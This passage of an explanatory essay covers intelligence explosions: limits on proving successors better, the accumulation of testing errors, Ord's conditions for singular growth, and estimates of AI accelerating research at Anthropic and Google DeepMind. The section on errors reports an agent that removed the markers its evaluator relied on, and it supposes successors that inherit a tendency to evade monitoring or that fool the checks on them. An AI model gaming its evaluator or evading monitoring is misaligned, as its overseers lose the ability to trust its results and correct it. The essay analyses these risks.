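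He also found a loophole. If two parent agents each write part of Y and keep their part secret, neither knows all of Y's code, so the theorem does not require Y to score below either of them. But if a single agent designed both parents and could work out Y's code and truthfulness from what it knows about them, Y would still score below that agent.

### How far the idealization reaches

The agents in Alexander's theorem know everything that follows logically from what they know, however long the deduction would take. A designer that needed a million years to deduce what its child deduces in a second would still score higher. Alexander accepts that the child may be faster and better at solving problems, perhaps so fast that the parent could never simulate it. Speed and problem-solving ability matter most for an intelligence explosion.

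Real designers also don't know that their successors are truthful. An AI company has a complete copy of every model it trains but no proof that everything the model believes is true, and some of it is false. Without that knowledge, step 3 fails. The proof also covers only what Y could list if left alone with its original code, not what Y might learn from experiments.

The same reasoning would apply to an idealized human designer, so it is compatible with the fact that people have written chess programs that play far better than they do.

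Even if real agents met all the theorem's conditions, it would rule out only an infinite line of successors. An agent with a score above ω could have a child with a score of one million, and its descendants could then lose one point per generation for a million generations. Chalmers's argument needs only about fifty generations, with a 10% gain in each. Alexander's 2019 paper concluded only that an explosion is "at least not a foregone conclusion", and this kind of argument can't support a stronger claim.

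### What an agent can know about its own code

Alexander argues that an agent that printed an exact copy of itself to avoid any decline could not know that the copy was truthful. If it did, it would know both its own code and its own truthfulness, which versions of Gödel's incompleteness theorem rule out for suitably idealized agents.

In his reply to Silver and colleagues, Alexander gives an informal version of this argument for RL agents. Suppose an agent has source code k, and on every turn the environment offers it a reward for choosing an action other than the one k outputs. The agent cannot do this, because whatever it does is what k outputs. But if it knew that its code was k and that k was an agent, it would know that k always outputs an action, so it could run k, see the action and choose a different one. Alexander concludes that the agent cannot know both that its code is k and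 that k is an agent. If he is right, a parent in M_f, which has to prove that each child is an agent, could prove this about its own code only if it did not recognise the code as its own.

Alexander calls this argument speculative, and it has few practical consequences. An agent that tried to predict its next action by running its own code would never finish, because that code would have to run itself again, and so on. But an agent doesn't need such a prediction to design a successor. A coding agent can read its own files, edit a copy and see how the copy performs.

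### Errors that accumulate

Testing avoids these logical obstacles because it doesn't require a proof, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on it. But even a good test sometimes passes a worse successor, and the risk that this has happened at least once grows with each generation. If each generation has an independent 1% chance of adopting a worse successor, the chance of doing so at least once in n generations is 1 − 0.99^n. The table shows the results of this calculation for three error rates.

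| Chance of error per generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

How much an error matters depends on what went wrong. If one successor in Chalmers's line of fifty 10% gains were 10% worse than its parent, the line would still end at 96 times its starting ability, rather than 117. That would hardly slow an explosion. A hidden defect, such as a tendency to evade monitoring, could be much more serious if every later generation inherited it.

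Wu and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in a simple simulation where a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method. When a quick check on eight sampled tasks decided which changes to keep, 76.5% of the 40-round runs accepted at least one change that was not an improvement. Some of these changes had no effect, so fewer runs accepted a harmful one.

Their solution sets a limit on the total risk and gives each test a shrinking part of it. With a total of 5%, the first test may have a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and so on. The chance of any such mistake is then at most 5%, even over an endless series of tests. The guarantee assumes that the agent cannot alter the tests or the record of how much risk it has used. This assumption failed in the case that Sakana AI reported, where an agent removed the markers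 that its evaluator relied on.

Stricter tests need more data. Suppose a successor answers 2 percentage points more questions correctly than its parent, and the designer wants a 90% chance of recognising this. Under a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 59,000 test questions are enough for the first test and about 116,000 for the fiftieth. More efficient tests may need fewer. The number is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so recognising a gain of 0.2 points takes a hundred times as many questions. A cautious designer may also stop making progress. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar system that rejects changes whenever the evidence is unclear, and acknowledges that the system might keep rejecting them indefinitely.

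Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, calculates how severe this trade-off can be. Suppose a check gives each proposed change a score, and safe changes score one standard deviation higher on average than unsafe ones. If the check may pass only one in a million unsafe changes, it will pass only about 87 in a million safe ones. A check that proves safety can avoid the trade-off. Scrivens tried such a check on the language model GPT-2. It accepted only changes small enough for a mathematical bound to guarantee their safety, and it passed 35% of the safe changes and none of the unsafe ones. The guarantee depended, however, on estimates of how sensitive the model was to changes.

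The trade-off is less severe if the scores overlap only because of random noise. Averaging 25 independent tests would widen the gap from one standard deviation to five, and about 60% of safe changes would then pass. More testing does not help if safe and unsafe systems behave identically in every test and differ only afterwards.

### When the test measures the wrong thing

No automated check can judge every possible program correctly. Moser and colleagues prove this by supposing that such a check exists and constructing a candidate that runs the check on itself. The candidate then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Keeping the check secret makes such a candidate harder to build but does not remove the flaw.

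With a time limit and a finite number of candidates, a designer can avoid this trick by testing every candidate. But the result is then reliable only for performance within the time limit. Moser and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong without any deception. With ten tasks, it works like this:

- The original program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the test, so its test score is 0.
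- Each successor solves one more task quickly, but fails one more task completely.
- After five rounds, the test score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five.

Every successor passes an exact test of the time-limited score but is worse if answers given after the time limit also count. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the problem. It is harder to test for qualities that appear only much later, such as how good a successor's own successors will be. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, addresses this last problem.

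### What an explosion needs and what a guarantee needs

An intelligence explosion can happen without proof that each successor is better, as long as successors are better often enough. Natural selection produced human intelligence without any proofs, and AI companies have built many generations of better models by testing them. The Löbian obstacle, the theorem of Moser and colleagues, and Alexander's limits on self-knowledge are therefore little help in judging whether an explosion is possible. They matter mainly to someone who wants a guarantee that it will go well.

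Practical limits on testing could hold back both recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. If gains shrink from one agent to the next, they take much more testing to detect, which could slow or stop the process. The process could also stall while appearing to work if test scores rise but the agents' ability to design better agents does not.

The logical limits could still prevent an explosion if the designer itself required proof about its successor. An AI that could not prove its successor would share its goals might decide not to build one, an example of what Chalmers calls a motivational defeater. A designer that accepted statistical evidence would not have this reason to stop.

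Even a perfect proof would not make an explosion beneficial. A Gödel machine proves that a rewrite will increase utility as its makers defined it. If they defined it badly, the machine would become provably better at pursuing the wrong goal. Moser and colleagues note that their theorem does not apply to a check that consults a human, who could notice a badly defined goal. But people make mistakes and need time to examine each successor.

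## How fast the generations must follow one another

The generation time is the time it takes to design, train, check and deploy a successor. Chalmers mostly counts generations in his argument without considering how long each one lasts, and the growth equations based on Jones's work treat progress as continuous, with no separate generations. Ord included the generation time and found that singular growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date, is much harder to get than those equations suggest.

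### Doublings that take less and less time

Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and that AI systems running on the new computers then do the research for the next doubling. They think twice as fast, so they finish in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The AI researchers in this model become faster but never more intelligent.

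This is Ord's simplified version of a model by a pioneer of machine learning theory, Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The original also includes money. If c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, then

dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = k c

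In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them when computing is cheap. In the second, a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. Solomonoff chose k so that the human community alone, with c = 1, would double the computing power per dollar every four years. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists have. At that level of spending, he calculated that c reaches infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5, so a hundredfold cut in spending lengthens the wait less than fivefold.

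Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, most likely because computing would stop getting cheaper so regularly. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor, and he had only "faith" that undiscovered ones would follow. He still thought growth of at least a hundredfold within 11 years was very likely.

### Moravec's threshold

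In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback that would still make growth infinite in a finite time. He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which gives this result. But he called the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is merely exponential. To his surprise, growth again becomes infinite in a finite time if speed rises with the square of knowledge.

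Ord presents the threshold in terms of generations, which makes it easier to see. If the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first, successive generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on times as long as the first. These add up to about 1.64, so infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the nth generation works only n times as fast, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. It grows very slowly, though, and a million generations together take only about 14 times as long as the first.

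A small change to the growth rule can separate the two cases. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that under dx/dt = x(1 + log x), a close relative of the I log I rule, x stays finite at every date, but that squaring the bracket makes x infinite at t = 1. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word "singularity", preferred a rule under which growth stays finite. According to Ord, he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

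### Improvement in steps

In a smooth equation, every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. But an AI model can't help build its successor until it exists, so improvement comes in steps. A smooth curve still works well enough when the steps are short. For example, when a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, feedback grows in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI development, a step can last months or years, so a smooth curve may be less accurate.

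Take the rule that growth equals capability squared. In its smooth form, dA/dt = A², a system that starts at 1 reaches infinity at t = 1. In its stepwise form, each generation adds the square of its own capability:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

This gives 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles at each step, but every result is finite. The same is true of any other stepwise rule, however steep, because a finite number of finite additions has a finite sum. If every generation takes the same time, only finitely many happen before any given date, so growth cannot reach infinity in finite time.

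The table shows this sequence with generations of one year, together with the average doubling time during each year.

| Year | Capability at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 3 | 42 | 4.3 months |
| 4 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | 1.1 months |

The doubling time falls towards zero even though the generation time stays at a year. A falling doubling time therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential, but not that it will reach infinity in a finite time. In Eth and Davidson's examples, ever-shorter doublings lead to infinity within months, but only because their equation sets no lower limit on the generation time.

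### The theorem

The central result of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* covers every case in which generations may differ in length. Let Tₙ be the time that the nth generation takes and Aₙ the capability it reaches. Growth is singular exactly when both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- Aₙ eventually passes every finite level.

Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzles about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. He calls the condition on capability the boundlessness condition. Both are necessary for capability to grow without limit in a finite time. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations happen before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has a bound, even infinitely many generations cannot take it past that bound.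 Together the conditions are sufficient, because capability then passes every level before the total time is up.

Both conditions must hold, and one of Ord's examples shows how little the size of the gains matters. The nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of A, where A is the current capability. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in just over two years. Yet the growth is not singular, because the generation times add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no finite total.

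In the other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, very slightly less than in the first, and adds only 1/n to capability. After 50 years, capability has risen by less than 70 points, and it stays far behind the first process until the last instant. But the generation times add up to about 100.6 years and the gains have no limit, so capability reaches infinity at that point, which it never does in the first process.

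For Good's argument, this means that singular growth requires design times to shrink quickly enough. Each machine can be only slightly better than the one before, and the improvements can even get smaller with each generation. A long line of brilliant designers that each needed a year would not produce singular growth.

The theorem is true almost by definition, so nobody is likely to dispute it. It takes the generation times as given and does not cover how AI would shorten them. Ord also makes a separate claim about the real world, which he considers very likely, that generation times cannot get arbitrarily close to zero. It is hard to disagree, since physically building and running a system takes some time.

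### A floor under the generation time

Suppose each generation in the Solomonoff example must take at least three months. The first four doublings then take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3 months. By the end of year four, when the original model reaches infinity, computing speed has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting level. After that, it grows at an ordinary exponential rate, doubling four times a year for an annual factor of 16.

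The height of the floor matters a great deal, as the table shows.

| Shortest possible generation | Speed after four years | Growth in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | – |
| One day | 2,048 times | About 10¹¹⁰ times |
| One month | 64 times | 4,096 times |
| Three months | 32 times | 16 times |
| Six months | 16 times | 4 times |

Any minimum time between generations rules out infinite growth in a finite time. But a minimum of one day would make little practical difference, because growth would still reach physical limits long before the end of the following year. Judging how dangerous the loop could be requires knowing the minimum, which the theorem doesn't give.

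With a floor on generation time, growth eventually becomes exponential because each generation doubles computing speed. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, growth would eventually become linear. If each generation multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would stay faster than exponential even with the floor.

Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation improves on the last by a fixed proportion, and from this he derives four phases of progress. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. It accelerates as automation shortens the generations, becomes a steady but much faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off near a ceiling. In the example where a generation takes at least three months, growth would rise from about 41% a year to 1,500% a year before any ceiling mattered.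 The ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, and might be well below the highest intelligence physically possible.

### What takes the time

Redesigning a scaffold takes only seconds, but Ord expects such fast loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, so the pace eventually depends on slower loops. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he lists imagining that AI research is just programming as a common mistake. Faster coding shortens a generation only by the time people would have spent coding.

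Much of the remaining time between generations goes into training the new model. AI systems could speed up training, and Eth and Davidson considered a loop in which each generation trains faster than the last. Ord expects training time to stop falling at some finite limit. Companies can also use faster training to produce either the same model in less time or a larger model in the same time. A company that always chose the larger model would get bigger improvements but no shorter generations.

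Researchers have to run experiments before the training run to find out which changes are worth including, and they have to test the result afterward. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) lists rising validation costs as one possible limit on long-term growth, and notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. Improvements that depend on better chips also have to wait for those chips to be manufactured.

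### Whether an improvement has to wait

Later work supports the view that delays matter, but shows that discrete steps alone do not prevent singular growth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, modelled improvements that arrive one at a time, at random moments, and take effect immediately. The more capable the system, the sooner the next improvement arrives on average. In this model, growth is certain to be singular if r, the returns parameter, is above 1, and cannot be singular otherwise.

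Li and colleagues illustrate this with an r of about 1.39. If each improvement doubles capability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, each later wait is on average 24% shorter than the one before, and capability reaches infinity after an average of 19 months. This agrees with Ord's theorem, because waits that shrink by a constant percentage have a finite total. Li and colleagues stress that such dates are not forecasts.

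In the model, a fixed delay between making an improvement and being able to use it prevents capability from becoming infinite in a finite time, however short the delay is. Capability instead grows as an exponential of an exponential. In the long run, its logarithm is multiplied by roughly r over each delay. At that pace, a tenfold gain would become a gain of about 4,900 times after four more delays.

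So the disagreement is about whether improvements can be used immediately. Some can, such as faster training code, which is useful in the next experiment. But an idea that makes the model itself more capable doesn't help the research until someone has trained a model with it, and people mostly mean this kind of improvement when they talk about a better designer. The version with a delay therefore seems more realistic, though the delay may shrink for a while.

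*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number much like the k of a uranium pile. It compares how strongly a gain in AI capability raises research productivity with how quickly further research gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. The length of the cycle does not change whether the effect grows, but it limits how fast it can grow, and more chips or researchers cannot raise that limit. If the number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months.

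### Which numbers can go to infinity

All these results depend on how capability is measured. As with chess ratings, the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, and Ord sees no general agreement on which kind of scale is natural for AI. Whether growth counts as faster than exponential can depend on that choice. For example, the series 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442 grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithms, about 0.3, 0.8, 1.6, 3.3 and 6.5, grow roughly exponentially.

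Singular growth is more robust to a change of measure than steady percentage growth. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. Chalmers conceded that his steady percentage gains disappear on a rescaled measure. Ord's test for singular growth avoids that problem for any two measures that can only go to infinity together.

Some measures can reach infinity in a finite time without an intelligence explosion. Suppose an AI system fails at 10% of its tasks, and its failure rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per failure is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This follows the curve of singular growth, even though reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

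Ord calls such cases coordinate singularities, a physics term for infinities that come from how people describe a thing rather than from the thing itself. For example, the mathematics of black holes once seemed to break down at their outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that only the choice of coordinates caused this.

METR's measure of AI progress, the length of the software tasks AI can complete, resembles time between failures. A system with an infinite value could do that kind of task perfectly for any length of time, but might still be poor at creative work or at learning from experience. Ord also sees little reason for a rise in this measure to make generations rapidly shorter, because it describes how long a system can keep working, not how fast it works. If present training methods cannot teach skills that lack a clear way to score answers, even computational efficiency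 might go to infinity without producing a system that surpasses people at everything.

### Dangerous without being singular

A few years of data could not establish that growth was singular, because that depends on all future generation times, and a slow stretch could give way to a fast one or the reverse. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the next and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never become infinite, even though the early gains may look like the start of a singularity. Ord still counts a measured r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and wants AI companies to report their generation times as well. Even perfect knowledge of the process would leave the date uncertain. In the random model of Li and colleagues, the relative uncertainty about the time remaining does not shrink as the explosion gets closer.

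For most practical purposes, it matters little whether growth would reach infinity in finite time, because finite growth can also be extremely fast. Burtsev assumed a delay of half a year and a fixed limit to capability, which together rule out infinite growth. Yet in his scenario with the strongest feedback, AI goes from human-level generality to superintelligence in less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. These figures are not predictions, because he chose the positions of both milestones and the strength of the feedback for illustration.

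Solomonoff worried about even a hundredfold expansion of the scientific community. He asked readers to imagine a century of discoveries and inventions, including relativity, nuclear weapons, lasers and the digital computer, arriving in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it.

Ord worries that larger jumps between one AI model and the next would give society less chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. Faster growth also turns a small lead in time into a large lead in capability. If capability doubles every two years, a company six months ahead of its rival has a system about 19% better. If it doubles every three months, as it does above the floor in the Solomonoff example, the same lead makes the company's system four times as good.

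## How much AI has sped up AI research inside companies

Ord wants AI companies to report how long each generation takes. So far they have mostly published figures on how much faster AI makes their work, and these figures measure four different things:

1. The amount of code that each engineer adds.
2. Researcher speed, meaning how much useful work a researcher does in a day, including the reading, planning and thinking that involve no code.
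3. Progress in algorithms, meaning how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance falls.
4. Progress in overall capability, which depends on algorithms and also on how much computing power goes into training.

The speed-up usually gets smaller further down the list. Engineers who write eight times as much code still have to decide what to write, so their research output grows less than eightfold. Doubling progress in algorithms less than doubles the growth of capability, because part of that growth comes from larger training runs.

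### Code written

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In early 2025, before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Each engineer's daily output of code stayed level from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times as high as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and nobody would otherwise have done some of the jobs. In April 2026, for example, Claude produced over 800 fixes that made one type of error a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have spent that much of an engineer's time on the fixes, so they may be worth much less to it than four years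 of work.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. But people still have to review the code, and this became a bottleneck as the volume grew. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

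### From code to researcher speed

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what eight times as much code implies for the speed of a researcher. Suppose researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI arrived. If their output of code then rises M-fold and their other work stays the same, a standard economic model gives a speed-up of

U = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

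The model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa found that the estimated overall speed-up hardly changes if this is wrong. If other work is a severe bottleneck, researchers will shift their time towards it, so AI must have made coding very fast for them to produce eight times as much code. In one such case, they code 23 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time coding, and the overall speed-up is 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, they spend 95% of their time coding, at only about four times the old speed, and the overall speed-up is 3.1.

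The value of the extra code makes more difference. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to 2.3–2.7. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, the range falls to 1.8–2.1. The 1.83 figure comes from only ten developers in an earlier METR trial, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 2.57.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. It counts only AI's help with coding, so the true figure would be higher if AI also helps researchers plan experiments or interpret results. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

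### Why people misjudge their own speed

Researchers give higher figures when asked directly. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. In October, staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls, and their average answer was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The March and October polls were too different to show that the speed-up tripled in seven months.

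METR's trial of experienced open-source developers is the best-known reason to distrust self-reported speedups. Between February and June 2025, METR randomly assigned the developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That slowdown is now out of date, since the developers were using models from early 2025. Kwa attributes part of the developers' misjudgment to inexperience with AI. METR started a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that the data were an unreliable guide to the current effect. Kwa explains that developers had come to prefer using AI so strongly that a randomised trial was no longer possible. This suggests that the tools had become more useful, but it also left METR without a good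 way to measure how much more.

One source of error is work that people take on only because AI makes it quick. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build a chart in an hour that would once have taken 20 hours. The researcher may feel 20 times faster, but if the chart is worth only an hour of ordinary work, AI hasn't sped up the research. Anthropic tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway, but it still expects that the true speed-up in March was somewhat less than fourfold.

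The wording and setting of a survey also matter. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people had spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

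Even a perfectly accurate answer would describe one person's work and not the company's, which can still be held up by its slowest step.

### Tests of Claude's research skills

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research, which is evidence about what AI could contribute rather than how much it has already sped up research. In one test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

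These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. AlphaEvolve's gain on real Gemini training code was only 23%. The comparison between models is more informative. It shows very rapid progress on a task that, much like those in TasteVal, has a fixed goal and an exact score.

A more open-ended project tested whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. A group of Claude agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly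 to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgment. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive approach, showed Claude the session up to that point, and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, in April 2026.

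Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so this does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. Researchers in the middle of a project do not know whether they have chosen well, so always following Claude's advice could do more harm than good. The rise from 51% to 64% still suggests that the models are improving.

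### METR's measurement of capability

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure how fast a leading company's models are improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

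Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were really closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

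The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The index also depends on estimates of how hard each task is, and the choices behind those estimates matter at least as much. If a model goes from solving 60% of the tasks to 80%, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder the newly solved tasks are. Different assumptions about the spread of difficulty gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

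When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look larger than it is.

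The length of the software tasks that AI can complete, METR's older measure, is also growing faster. Anthropic reports that it now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months before. That is 1.75 times the earlier pace, but the trend covers AI models in general and does not show what caused the speedup.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and Tadepalli (2026) puts it below half in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*.

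Outsiders cannot check this attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other companies move faster. This is plausible, but the public has to rely on METR's judgment. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety work, although METR had not yet reached any conclusion about that division.

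### How the figures fit together

The speed-ups in the table differ from one another mainly because they measure different things.

| What the figure measures | Speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Code written per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's records for the second quarter of 2026 |
| Researcher speed | About 2.5 | Kwa's calculation from the code figure |
| Researcher speed, in the researchers' own opinion | 4 in March, 12 in October | Polls of Anthropic staff |
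| Progress in algorithms | 2 to 3 | Cotra's inference from METR's findings |
| Progress in capability | 1.9 | METR's analysis of benchmark scores |

Anthropic redacted the estimates that METR saw, so Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the figure for algorithms from the growth in capability. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

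Suppose that better algorithms and larger training runs each supplied half of the growth in capability. If that growth doubles while training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to supply three times as much of it as before. If algorithms had supplied two-thirds of the growth at first, they would have to supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

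Researchers have to speed up more than algorithms do, because progress in algorithms also depends on computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which makes it 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, but both figures are very uncertain, so their agreement only weakly supports either.

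Kwa's estimate implies a smaller speedup. In his formula, progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55, so researchers who are 2.5 times as fast would make about 1.7 times as much progress in algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the growth in capability, capability would now grow only about 1.3 times as fast as before, well below METR's 1.9. The gap may be partly due to dates, since Kwa used data from the second quarter and METR's assessment ran to October. AI may also help with much more than code, or METR's central figure may be too high.

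### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress in overall capability at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. One reason was that Claude now scored near the maximum on the company's best tests, so they could no longer measure further improvement.

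The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speed-up of just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. All these estimates are far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so "not yet twice as fast" suggested more precision than Anthropic had.

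METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, but it makes the announcement a forecast rather than independent confirmation of METR's measurement. Cotra thinks METR's evidence alone shows that the threshold had already been crossed.

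### Google DeepMind's steadier trend

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and more investment of its own.

AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code too, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to the speed of progress, because two companies can both have AI write most of their code while only one measures a large acceleration.

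A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the lab, gave a different account. In an interview that came out on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

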